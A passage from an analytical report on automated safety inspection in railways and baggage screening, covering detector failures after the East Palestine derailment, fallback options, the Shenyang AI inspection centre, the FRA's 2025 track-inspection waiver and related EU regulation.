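| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 1.5% |

By June 2024, Norfolk Southern had put two people on duty and was aiming for three, according to the Los Angeles Times. The chance of a delay may be higher than the table shows if alerts tend to cluster, as they did that night. Staff also need breaks, and with one person on duty, even a short break leaves the whole network unwatched. The analyst told investigators that he had no formal lunch or bathroom breaks, and would run to get his food and hurry back.

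### New detectors, few new rules

After the derailment, Norfolk Southern announced plans to spend about $50 million on trackside equipment over two years. WYSU reported in December 2023 that the plan included more than 250 hot bearing detectors and 17 inspection portals. The railway also planned to space its bearing detectors no more than 15 miles apart, down from an average of 20 to 25. (The article gives these distances in feet, evidently by mistake.) The railway had already installed 17 acoustic detectors, which detect the noise a flawed bearing makes and may find the flaw before the bearing heats up.

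Federal rules have changed much less. In July 2024, according to Progressive Railroading, the FRA did not regulate where railways put trackside detectors or how they installed, operated and maintained them, unless a detector was connected to the signalling system. The Railway Safety Act, a bill that would require better trackside detection, cleared a House committee in May 2026 as part of a larger transport bill, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*. The Association of American Railroads objected that the package contained costly requirements with no proven safety benefit, and pointed out that 2025 was the industry's safest year on several measures.

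For now, US railways largely write their own alert rules, and accident investigators' recommendations don't necessarily become regulations. The FRA had fully implemented five of the 81 recommendations the NTSB made to it from 2015 to 2024, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. An FRA spokesperson said the agency was acting, or planning to act, on more than 70% of the 102 recommendations still open.

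With no federal rule, railways also decide for themselves what to do when a detector breaks down. A union official quoted by WYSU claimed that if a detector slows down too many trains, the railway will tell the maintainer to turn it off. The article gives no independent evidence for this, but an outsider would have trouble checking it without a federal rule.

Even one detector out of service can leave a long gap between readings. If the Salem detector had been off, the train would have travelled 30 miles between a reading of 38°F at Sebring and one of 253°F at East Palestine.

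### Why "no valid scan" can't mean "no defect"

An inspection system needs at least three results: alert, cleared and not examined. If its software can record only the first two, anything it fails to examine is likely to be marked as cleared because there was no alert.

This mistake hides a large difference in risk. In the earlier example of 100,000 items with 100 defects, an unexamined item is about 20 times as likely to be defective as a cleared one. If the scanner is down for a tenth of the items, about 10 defects pass without a scan and the software misses another 4.5. The total is 14.5, compared with 5 when every item is scanned.

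The system should record a result for each part of a railcar as well as for the whole car. For example, a portal might get clear pictures of the wheels while snow covers the coupler. The record should then show that the software cleared the wheels but did not examine the coupler, so that an inspector at the next yard knows to check it.

Missing readings also interfere with rules that look for trends. If a broken temperature detector records a zero or repeats its last value, a hot bearing may appear to have cooled or stayed the same. Recording a blank instead would let the software compare the next reading with the last valid one and allow for the longer distance. Two readings 30 miles apart are weaker evidence than three over the same stretch, so the railway might reasonably order an inspection after a smaller rise.

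Operators should also track unreadable scans by railcar. If 2% of the images of a part were unreadable at random, all three images in a set of three would be unreadable only once in 125,000 sets. When the same car keeps producing unreadable images, the cause is probably lasting, such as thick dirt or a ladder in front of the part. Another scan is then unlikely to help, so someone should look at the car.

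### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on the possible harm, the cause of the failure and whether staff can get to the item.

| Fallback | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the train or hold the parcel | The fault could cause a derailment or a fire | It blocks the line or fills the storage space |
| Slow the train down | An inspection point is close and the fault is less dangerous at low speed | The fault can keep getting worse |
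| Scan again | The cause was temporary, such as glare or a badly placed bag | A lasting obstruction will spoil the next scan too |
| Inspect by hand | There are few items and a person can reach the part | It is slow, and people also miss defects |
| Return to the earlier inspection schedule | The system will be out for a long time, or nobody trusts its results | It needs staff who still have the time and skill |

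Slowing down lets the train keep moving, but it may not prevent a bearing from failing. Before the East Palestine derailment, the train averaged only about 30 miles an hour between Salem and East Palestine, and the bearing still failed. A lower speed would have reduced the damage, since a train at 30 miles an hour has about half the energy of the same train at 42. If a bearing may already be burning, the crew should stop as soon as they safely can. For a minor fault that grows slowly, a reduced speed as far as the next yard may be enough.

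Returning to the earlier inspection schedule matters most where automation has replaced an inspection. CPKC's trains can skip a brake test if the wheel-temperature detectors raise no alert, so a train that passes a broken detector should get the test. FreightWaves' *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests* describes a waiver that lets railways cut some visual track inspections while they use automated ones. Those visual inspections would need to resume if the automated ones stopped. A broken portal is less urgent if it only adds to the ordinary inspection. The railway loses some protection, but can usually keep running trains if the inspectors do their full job.

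Baggage lines have much less time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a line handles 600 bags an hour and has belt space for 100 more. If the battery software fails and staff hold every bag, the belt fills in ten minutes. Four screeners working without breaks could just keep up by checking every image instead, if each image took the 23 seconds that screeners spent on a battery alarm in EASA's airport trial. Opening every bag at five minutes each would take 50 people.

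The airport has to choose its fallback before the software fails. Screeners might check every image on some flights, while staff send other bags to a second scanner. In EASA's trial, moving bags to the airport's other scanner would have kept the explosives check but not the battery check.

A partial failure is easy to overlook. If only the battery-detection program stops, the scanner still produces images, the explosives software still raises alarms, and the bags keep moving. Staff may see nothing wrong except fewer alarms. The program should send a regular signal that it is working, and an alarm should sound if the signal stops.

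Parcel carriers have more choice because most parcels can wait. A carrier can move unscanned parcels to a later flight, or send them by road where the rules allow, since a driver can pull over if a fire starts. However, unscanned parcels may contain undeclared batteries, so the carrier shouldn't store a large number of them together without fire protection. It could first release parcels from senders with good records and focus manual checks on parcels whose descriptions suggest electronics.

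### Staffing at the Shenyang centre

A freight-car inspection centre in Shenyang, north-east China, shows how software can save labour and also make a fallback harder to staff. Trackside cameras at 62 sites take about 5,000 pictures of each train. A depot manager says in *一分钟“过”一列火车 这个“AI检测中心”不简单* (人民网, 2026), an article on the People's Daily website, that staff used to look at all of them. The software now picks out about 200 suspicious pictures for review. The 56 people on shift handle more than 1,700 trains and 90,000 to 100,000 cars a day.

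The software draws a box around each possible fault, but many boxes mark only oil stains, plastic bags or standing water, according to 杨 and 刘 (2026) in *AI赋能丨记好车轱辘“数字病历”，识别“底盘”隐藏风险*, a Science and Technology Daily article. When reviewers confirm a fault, such as a cracked part or a broken handbrake chain, they send its picture and location to the handheld devices of staff near the train. This is more direct than the email at Norfolk Southern's desk, although neither article mentions a deadline for field staff to respond.

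Each reviewer now handles more than 1,900 cars a day, up from 800. A day's traffic of 95,000 cars therefore takes about 50 reviewer-days, compared with about 119 at the old rate. But the railway also merged four centres into one in early 2026, and the depot manager credits the merger with a gain of more than 60%. If the merger and the software had separate effects, the software would account for a gain of roughly 50%, rather than the full 140%.

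The old workload leaves some doubt about how thorough the earlier inspections were. At about 56 cars per train, a person who handled 800 cars a day had to look at more than 70,000 pictures. That allows 0.6 seconds for each in a 12-hour shift without breaks, though staff may have viewed several at once. Reviewers now have about 6 seconds per picture. They can look more carefully at the 200 pictures the software picks from each train, but they don't see the other 4,800. The manager says the software finds faults more accurately than people did, but gives no figures.

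If the software fails, the smaller review staff won't be able to inspect every car. If the 56 people are the whole day's review staff, they could inspect 44,800 cars a day at the old rate, or 47% of the traffic. If the merger really made everyone 60% faster, they might manage 75%. They may also be out of practice at searching images the software hasn't marked.

At the lower rate, a six-hour outage would leave about 12,500 cars waiting for review. Once the software was working again, the 56 reviewers could handle about 106,000 cars a day, only 11,000 more than arrive, so clearing the backlog would take them more than a day. By then many of the trains would have reached their destinations, so during an outage the centre should inspect the most dangerous traffic first, such as tank cars carrying flammable liquid and trains about to enter long tunnels.

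Merging the four centres also means that a power cut could stop reviews for the whole network rather than just part of it. The railway could reduce this risk by keeping a small backup centre with its own power and network connection, and using it regularly so that staff know it works.

Shenyang plans better for bad weather. The cameras have wipers and fans that keep light rain and snow off the lenses, and the system forecasts the weather at the camera sites 48 to 72 hours ahead. Before a blizzard, the railway starts extra manual inspections outdoors, according to 人民网. Starting early gives managers time to find inspectors, which would be much harder after snow had covered the lenses. But inspectors will also have trouble seeing under the cars in heavy snow, so the railway may still need to slow or delay some trains.

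### Who can restart

After an alert, someone has to decide whether the train can move or the parcel can fly. Sanders (2023), in *A Norfolk Southern Policy Lets Officials Order Crews to Ignore Safety Alerts*, found that the railroad's alert desk could tell crews to disregard an alert and continue at no more than 30 miles an hour when "information is available confirming it is safe to proceed".

Someone must be able to release a train after a critical alert, because detectors raise false alarms and a train can't wait on the main line forever. If the alert is for a hot bearing, an inspection of the bearing or a normal reading from a second detector would be good evidence that the alarm was false. The lack of an alert from an earlier detector would be much weaker evidence, since a bearing can heat up quickly. An operator should list the acceptable evidence for each type of critical alert and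 require the person who releases the train to record which evidence they had.

That person should be qualified to judge the defect and shouldn't report to the manager responsible for keeping trains on time. The crew should be able to stop the train on their own authority, but should need a mechanical specialist's agreement to restart it after a critical alert. If the specialist can't be reached, the train should stay where it is or, if the fault allows, move at walking pace to the nearest safe siding.

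Putting the inspection system itself back into service is a separate decision. Someone has to check that the system finds defects, as well as that its cameras have power. A quick test with 20 known defects, like the monthly test for drift, should reveal a badly aimed camera or wrong software settings. Items whose images were stored during the outage should keep their "not examined" label until the software has processed those images.

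At airports, responsibility is split between the airlines and whoever runs the scanners. The airport might restart a baggage line when the explosives check is working, without asking whether the battery check is too. The airport and its airlines should agree beforehand on who can stop the line, who can restart it and who must be told that some bags went unscanned.

Staff should copy the evidence before they return equipment to service. After the East Palestine derailment, Norfolk Southern gave investigators some of the locomotive's data and video. Ten days later, the NTSB asked for more video, showing the train passing the last four detectors. The locomotives were already back in service, and new recordings had overwritten that video.

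## When may an automated check replace a human inspection?

Regulators have let automation replace a few specific inspections, usually on the condition that people resume them if the automated check fails. The largest case is a US waiver of 5 December 2025, which lets railways inspect track by eye once a week instead of twice if they also run a track geometry measurement system (TGMS) over it every month. The waiver covers only track, so it doesn't let a camera portal replace the inspection of railcars. Its main safeguard is a count of the defects the TGMS finds, so if the system starts missing defects, track can appear to be in better condition than it is.

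### The terms of the waiver

In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked the FRA to relax the track inspection rules for its members. In its decision letter, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) agreed to a smaller change and opened it to all US railways, including commuter lines:

| | Ordinary rule for busy lines | Railways' request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
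| TGMS run | Optional | Monthly | At least monthly |
| Serious geometry defect | Act at once | Within 48 hours | Act on notification |
| Other geometry defect | Act at once | Within 72 hours | Within 24 hours of notification |
| Return to the ordinary schedule | Not applicable | After two months over a limit | The next inspection week |

The limits in the last row are 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 serious geometry defects per 100 miles tested. A railway that exceeds either limit must return to two visual inspections a week until both rates are back within the limits.

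Whether a measurement counts as a defect depends on the speed limit. US rules divide track into classes, and the faster classes have tighter tolerances. On Class 4 track, where freight trains may run at 60 miles an hour, the rails may be at most 57.5 inches apart. The limit is 57.75 inches for Classes 2 and 3, and 58 inches for Class 1, where freight trains are limited to 10 miles an hour. If the TGMS measures 57.6 inches on Class 4 track, the track has a geometry defect because it meets only the Class 3 limit. At 57.9 inches it meets only the Class 1 limit, a drop of three classes, and the FRA treats a drop of two or more as serious.

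The railway must "protect" each defect, which can mean repairing it or slowing trains to a speed the track is fit for. The 24 hours start when a qualified employee has reviewed and validated the data, not when the sensors pass over the defect. The FRA requires a prompt review but sets no deadline for it, and neither did the alert rule before the East Palestine derailment. A railway that reviews its data every few hours will protect most defects within about a day, but one that lets the data wait over a weekend could take several days.

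### Seven years of tests and refusals

Commuter railways have had waivers of this kind since 1974, running staffed measuring cars every three months. The freight railways wanted to use unstaffed systems on ordinary trains, and in 2018 the FRA began approving test programmes. BNSF started with 1,348 miles of track in Nebraska and Wyoming, and in January 2021 the FRA let it expand to 4,635 miles on its busiest route. Norfolk Southern tested about 1,040 miles between Virginia and Ohio and gradually cut visual inspections there to two a month.

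The FRA then stopped the expansion in March 2022, refusing BNSF a further extension and Norfolk Southern a waiver for most of its network, according to FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*. The FRA accepted that Norfolk Southern's test had succeeded under the conditions tried, but wanted conclusive data that the railway could control the added risk from fewer visual inspections. It also wanted to wait for an advisory committee of railways, unions and suppliers to agree on a general rule. A working group met 11 times, and the FRA closed the task in March 2024 without an agreement.

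BNSF sued the FRA for refusing the extension. In June 2024 a federal appeals court rejected every reason the agency had given, and the FRA granted the extension in August. The ruling was about the FRA's reasoning, so it doesn't settle how many visual inspections a railway can safely drop.

Former officials told FreightWaves that the refusals were political and that the FRA had begun to reject any waiver the unions opposed. The FRA replied that its safety experts decide independently and that railways often submit incomplete data. In *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!*, Vantuono welcomed the 2025 waiver but quoted a rail safety expert who called its conditions "appallingly asinine".

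### What the trigger measures

The FRA's reason for the limits is that a railway with too many geometry defects isn't maintaining its track and needs more inspection. This works as long as the TGMS keeps finding the same share of defects. Suppose a group of lines has 3 defects per 100 miles:

| Share the TGMS finds | Defects counted per 100 miles | Visual inspections required |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | Two a week |
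| 70% | 2.1 | Two a week |
| 60% | 1.8 | One a week |
| 30% | 0.9 | One a week |

The track is equally bad in every row, but a worse track geometry measurement system (TGMS) finds fewer defects, and one that found none would have a perfect score. As the system gets worse, the railway therefore drops below the limit and may inspect less often, just when it most needs people to check the track.

Several other conditions reduce this risk. The equipment must meet an existing federal standard for such systems, and the railway must report whether it worked properly during each run. These conditions should expose a dead sensor or a system that doesn't measure what it should. They are less likely to catch a gradual loss of accuracy, such as a laser that has shifted slightly and now measures every gap as a tenth of an inch narrower than it is, because the log could still list the system as working.

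The railway must also check every TGMS defect on the ground. This field verification can reveal false alarms but not defects that the system missed. According to BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026), a notice from the track workers' union, inspectors couldn't find a third of the defects that CSX's systems reported. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been real. The TGMS measures the rails under a train's weight, which can push them apart, while an inspector with a gauge may be measuring them with no train on them.

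The remaining visual inspections give better evidence of misses. If an inspector finds the rails too far apart a day after the TGMS cleared them, either the system missed the defect or the track moved very quickly. The monthly reports must give the location and type of each defect and the date of each inspection, so the FRA can look for such cases. But inspectors can't reliably catch small errors in track geometry, which are hard to see from a moving vehicle.

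The strongest safeguard is the FRA's own fleet of measuring vehicles. The agency may run them over the same lines and compare the results with the railway's, which would reveal defects the railway's system had missed, but it hasn't committed to any number of runs. A fixed schedule of runs, with a rule that the railway must have found a minimum share of the defects the FRA finds, would close most of the gap in the trigger. The two runs would need to be close together in time, so that the track had little chance to change.

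A railway could also reduce its defect count by lowering the speed limit. A gap of 57.6 inches between the rails is a defect on Class 4 track but is allowed on Class 3, so a temporary speed restriction before the TGMS run would remove it from the count. The FRA forbids railways to impose a blanket restriction before a run and lift it afterwards without doing maintenance. But it encourages them to slow trains where they already know of a problem, provided the restriction stays until they repair the track.

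### The size of a reporting group

Each railway chooses how to group its lines when it calculates the two rates, and the size of the group affects what the limits can detect. Union Pacific divided about 2,200 miles of track into ten groups. In a group of average size, about 220 miles, a single serious defect in one monthly run gives a rate of 0.45 per 100 miles, more than four times the limit. Unless the railway runs the TGMS several times a month, such a group can meet the limit only if it has no serious defects.

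CSX put all of its 4,516 waiver miles into one group. In April 2026, before its waiver began, its systems tested 26,730 miles, counting repeated passes over the same track. They found 60 geometry defects (0.22 per 100 miles), one of which was serious (0.004 per 100 miles). At that volume of testing, CSX could find 534 geometry defects in a month, including 26 serious ones, without exceeding a limit.

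The defect rate is steadier in a large group, but a bad line can go unnoticed. CSX's group has 40 subdivisions, which average about 670 tested miles each. Ten serious defects in one of them would put that subdivision at 15 times the permitted rate, but would bring the whole group's rate to only about 0.04 per 100 miles. The FRA asks railways to consider traffic, tonnage and operating conditions when they form groups. It could also require each subdivision to meet a limit over a longer period.

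### What the trials can show

The railways' evidence is strongest on track geometry. BNSF told the FRA that its inspectors had found 4,796 geometry defects over 39.2 million miles, while its measuring cars found 64,657 over 97% fewer miles. The inspectors therefore found about 0.01 defects per 100 miles and the cars about 5.5. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology* gives similar rates, 0.01 and 4.54, from two years of testing. Differences in where each of them looked can't explain such a large gap. Brad Kerchof, a former director of research and tests at Norfolk Southern, told FreightWaves that an inspector in a vehicle is very unlikely to find a geometry defect once measuring cars run often, and that he would rather spend the time on problem spots.

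The track also improved during the trials. BNSF reported a 63% fall in geometry defects per 100 miles on its route between Los Angeles and Chicago, and Norfolk Southern reported a nearly fivefold fall. If the systems worked equally well throughout, the railways were finding defects sooner and repairing them.

But in the trials, the railways both measured the track more often and inspected it visually less often. More frequent measurement can explain the fall in geometry defects, and railways can do that without a waiver. To find out whether dropping a visual inspection is safe, the FRA would have to compare similar lines that all have frequent measurement, some with two visual inspections a week and others with one. Results from several of the early programmes can't show this, because the railway never went below the ordinary number of visual inspections.

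Norfolk Southern argued that fewer visual inspections could help. Inspectors who spent less time riding along the line had more time for switches and crossings, and they found more defects there. This is plausible, and would be a gain if railways kept the same number of inspectors. A higher count of switch defects could also mean the switches were getting worse. Kerchof himself worried that railways would use a reduced schedule to cut staff, leaving too few people for the extra inspections that floods and extreme heat require.

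The main objection is that a TGMS doesn't measure every kind of defect. In a U.S. Senate (2025) letter, twelve senators pointed out that inspectors look for 17 other kinds of track problem, such as broken ties, missing spikes and obstructions. A letter from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025) cites the September 2021 derailment of an Amtrak train at Joplin, Montana, which killed three passengers. After that accident, the NTSB concluded that automated geometry inspections "should not be used to supplant an inspector physically examining a track".

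Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads told The Hill that the systems detect the symptoms of problems such as rotten ties and shifting stone, which eventually put the rails out of position. That is true of many defects that develop slowly, but it doesn't help with a tree on the line, or with a washout like the one in the FRA's track study, which had not yet moved the rails.

The cost of dropping an inspection can be estimated for a defect that only a person can find. If inspections come every T days and each has a chance p of finding the defect, the average time before someone finds it is

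T × (1/p − ½)

This assumes that the defect appears at a random moment and that inspections are independent of each other. The second column below is for an inspector who never misses a defect. The third uses a 45% detection rate, roughly what inspectors in the FRA's study achieved on places critical to safety.

| Visual inspections | Average days in the track if inspectors find every defect | If they find 45% |
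|---|---|---|
| Two a week | 1.8 | 6 |
| One a week | 3.5 | 12 |
| Two a month | 7.6 | 26 |

Going from two inspections a week to one therefore doubles the time such a defect stays in the track. Six extra days hardly matter for a tie that takes years to rot, but they could matter a great deal for a washout or a broken rail. Railways also inspect after storms, however, and other people may notice the damage first. The railways' original request would have more than quadrupled the time, which helps explain why the FRA wanted results from weekly inspections before it considered cutting inspections further.

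For geometry defects, the benefit depends on how often the system runs. The waiver requires only one run a month, so a defect could go undetected for about 15 days on average even if the TGMS missed nothing. Vantuono reports that BNSF is fitting lasers under ordinary locomotives and expects to measure about 5 million miles a year on its 32,500-mile network. That averages one pass every two or three days, though busy lines will get more than quiet ones. With runs that frequent, the waiver could mean that staff find geometry defects much sooner but other defects somewhat later.

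### The first results from 2026

The four largest US freight railways began to use the waiver within about four months:

| Railway | Start in 2026 | Track covered |
|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific | 29 March | About 2,200 miles |
| BNSF, southern territory | 5 April | Part of about 23,900 miles |
| CSX | 1 July | About 4,500 miles |
| BNSF, northern territory | 5 July | The rest of BNSF's 23,900 miles |
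| Norfolk Southern | 2 August | Includes the line through Altoona, Pennsylvania |

BMWED estimates that the waiver covered nearly a third of the large railways' US track miles in July. The union also confirmed that Union Pacific and BNSF had cut visual inspections to one a week where their waivers were in force.

Railways must report to the FRA every month, and the agency is to publish the reports with its own analysis. The counts below come from summaries of the railways' filings by the union, which is a party to the dispute. The first three rows use data the railways submitted before they reduced inspections.

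| Filing | Defects found by inspectors | Of these, geometry defects | Defects found by TGMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF, before | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific, before | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX, before | 252 | 0 | 60 |
| BNSF South, first month | 2,560 | not given | 157 |
| Union Pacific, first month | about 610 | not given | 90 |

The union emphasises that inspectors found far more defects than the machines did. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) gives first-month totals of about 3,573 for inspectors and 454 for machines, though the figures on the union's own web page add up to 3,170 and 247. Most of the defects the inspectors found were of kinds that a TGMS isn't built to find. The totals therefore don't show that it works badly, but they do show how much of an inspector's work it can't do, which bears directly on whether it can replace one.

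The results are more favourable to the machines when only geometry defects are compared. In the filings from before the reductions, the TGMS accounts for 82% of the geometry defects on BNSF's two lists, 69% on Union Pacific's and all of them on CSX's. These are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many defects both the machines and the inspectors missed, and the union says the systems sometimes counted the same defect repeatedly.

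BNSF's serious defects are harder to explain. Its inspectors found at least 42 serious geometry defects and its systems found 10. Some of the 42 may have been on crossovers and diverging tracks, which the waiver doesn't require the TGMS to measure, or may have developed since the last run. If many were on main track that the system had recently cleared, the system is missing defects in a way the trigger wouldn't reveal. The FRA can check this from the defects' locations and dates. The union complains that neither BNSF nor Union Pacific filed the full measurements, without which an outsider can't tell whether a defect was visible in the data.

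Union Pacific responds in *What data shows about modern track inspections and rail safety* that defect counts are a poor measure of danger, since routine maintenance could safely deal with 96% of the defects its inspectors found on waiver routes. That is a fair point about the total, but the other 4% matter most. If the same share applies to the first month's 610 defects, about 24 of them presumably needed something more urgent.

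According to the union, three of Union Pacific's routes exceeded the limit for serious defects in the first month, which should have triggered the safeguard of returning to two visual inspections a week. Union Pacific's groups were so small that a single defect on each route might have been enough to exceed the limit. BNSF also reported more than 1,000 miles of track that its TGMS hadn't tested, and Union Pacific reported more than 100. Without a TGMS run, nothing replaces the weekly visual inspection that was dropped, so railways should resume that inspection wherever a monthly run is overdue.

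The union also counts three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver lines in little more than a month. We can't judge whether the waiver contributed without knowing what caused them and how many derailments those lines usually have. The same caution applies to derailments near Altoona. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports four just west of the city in 2026, two of them after the waiver took effect on 2 August. But Norfolk Southern said that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region and was using the TGMS as a supplement. If that is right, fewer visual inspections can't have caused those derailments.

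Norfolk Southern's choice could make the experiment more informative, because lines that keep all their visual inspections could serve as a comparison for those that dropped one. However, the FRA won't accept data from a railway that keeps them all as proof that inspections can safely be dropped. The FRA will decide after the first year whether to allow further reductions. The waiver runs until December 2030, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours it. Congress could end the experiment sooner by passing the Secure Tracks Act, a bipartisan bill that would write the twice-weekly visual inspection into law.

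### Railcars and brakes

No similar waiver lets US railways replace railcar inspections with camera portals. Federal rules require a qualified inspector to examine a freight car where it joins a train. If no such inspector is available, the crew must make a shorter check. An inspector can use a portal's alerts to decide where to look, but the absence of an alert doesn't count as an inspection.

The exception is brake inspection on certain routes. BNSF has a waiver to use wheel-temperature detectors much as CPKC does, so trains without an alert may skip an intermediate brake inspection. FreightWaves reports that 24,372 trains ran under the waiver from August 2019 to June 2023 and that 14,959 (61%) skipped the inspection. Alerts led to 41,092 brake repairs. BNSF saved about 11,200 hours of inspection but added about 23,100 hours of repair work. In April 2024 the FRA extended the waiver for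 three years, after the Brotherhood of Railway Carmen, the railcar inspectors' union, gave its support in return for more transparency.

The case for replacement is better for brakes than for track, because the detector tests the brakes on a moving train, while an inspector looks at one that is standing still. In a similar Union Pacific trial on coal trains, one detector in Wyoming found nearly three times as many defects as the visual inspection. The size of the advantage is uncertain. FreightWaves gives BNSF's detectors a tenfold advantage, and a derailment investigator quoted in the same article puts it at a hundredfold.

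None of these figures counts the bad brakes that the detectors missed. BNSF's plan to extend the waiver to more coal trains would have been a good chance to count them. According to the carmen's union's comment on the plan (BRC, 2021), a loaded train that passed the detector would skip the inspection at Amarillo, Texas. An empty one would skip the inspection at Temple, Texas, but still get a full inspection at Alliance, Nebraska. If inspectors at Alliance recorded the bad brakes on cars that the detector had cleared, BNSF would have a running estimate of how many the detector missed.

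The plan also had the right fallback, which was to give the standard manual inspection to any train that failed the detector test or had no valid test. In 2024, three years after the request, the FRA had still not decided on it. Union Pacific withdrew its own request for a renewal in August 2022 after the FRA failed to respond, even though a majority of the committee overseeing the trial had recommended one.

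Canada also uses exemptions. Under the Railway Safety Act, the transport minister can exempt a railway from a rule if doing so is in the public interest and unlikely to threaten safety. Such exemptions cover CN's remote inspections at Winnipeg and CPKC's use of wheel temperature to test brakes.

### European law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Under Article 6, software can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. A component counts as a *safety component* if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. The Act also lists uses that are high-risk, including safety components in managing road traffic and supplying electricity, gas and water, but the list does not include railways.

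A trackside portal is therefore probably not high-risk under the Act, even though a missed defect could derail a train. The portal isn't part of the wagons it photographs, and the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't cover it. Inspection software built into a locomotive would be more likely to count as high-risk, because rail vehicles need authorisation. But the Act's detailed duties don't apply directly to products under the EU's rail and aviation laws. Instead, the European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes technical rules for the two sectors.

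Article 14, on human oversight, requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people in charge can understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override a result, and stop the system. Most of these measures help with false alarms. To find missed defects as well, an operator has to go beyond this list and send reviewers some of the items the system has cleared.

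These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of some safety components that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The requirement addresses the danger a machine poses to people near it. Software that stops a baggage conveyor when someone reaches into it could therefore need this assessment, but software that looks for batteries in the bags probably doesn't, because it isn't protecting anyone from the machine. The regulation excludes rail vehicles, but not machinery mounted on them.

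For a European railway that wants to drop an inspection, ordinary rail safety law matters more than either of these. Before a significant change to its operations or maintenance, the railway has to identify the hazards, show how it will control them and have an independent body assess the work. These requirements apply whether or not the new method uses AI, and they cover the change in procedure as well as the software.

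### Approval of screening software

Airports can let software clear a bag on its own only for the threats that the authorities have tested it on. In Europe, government laboratories test explosives-detection equipment through a common process run by the European Civil Aviation Conference, an association of national authorities. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration tests the equipment and publishes a list of the machines that cargo screeners may use. The exact detection standards are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many missed threats they allow.

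A security approval doesn't show that a scanner can find lithium batteries. In 2024, EASA found no technical standard for that task and advised against an immediate mandate.

Airports and carriers can still use battery software as an added check, because it doesn't replace any required inspection. But staff could become less careful with other precautions if they begin to trust images the software has cleared. A carrier that hasn't independently measured how often its software misses batteries should keep questioning passengers and checking parcel descriptions as carefully as it did before.
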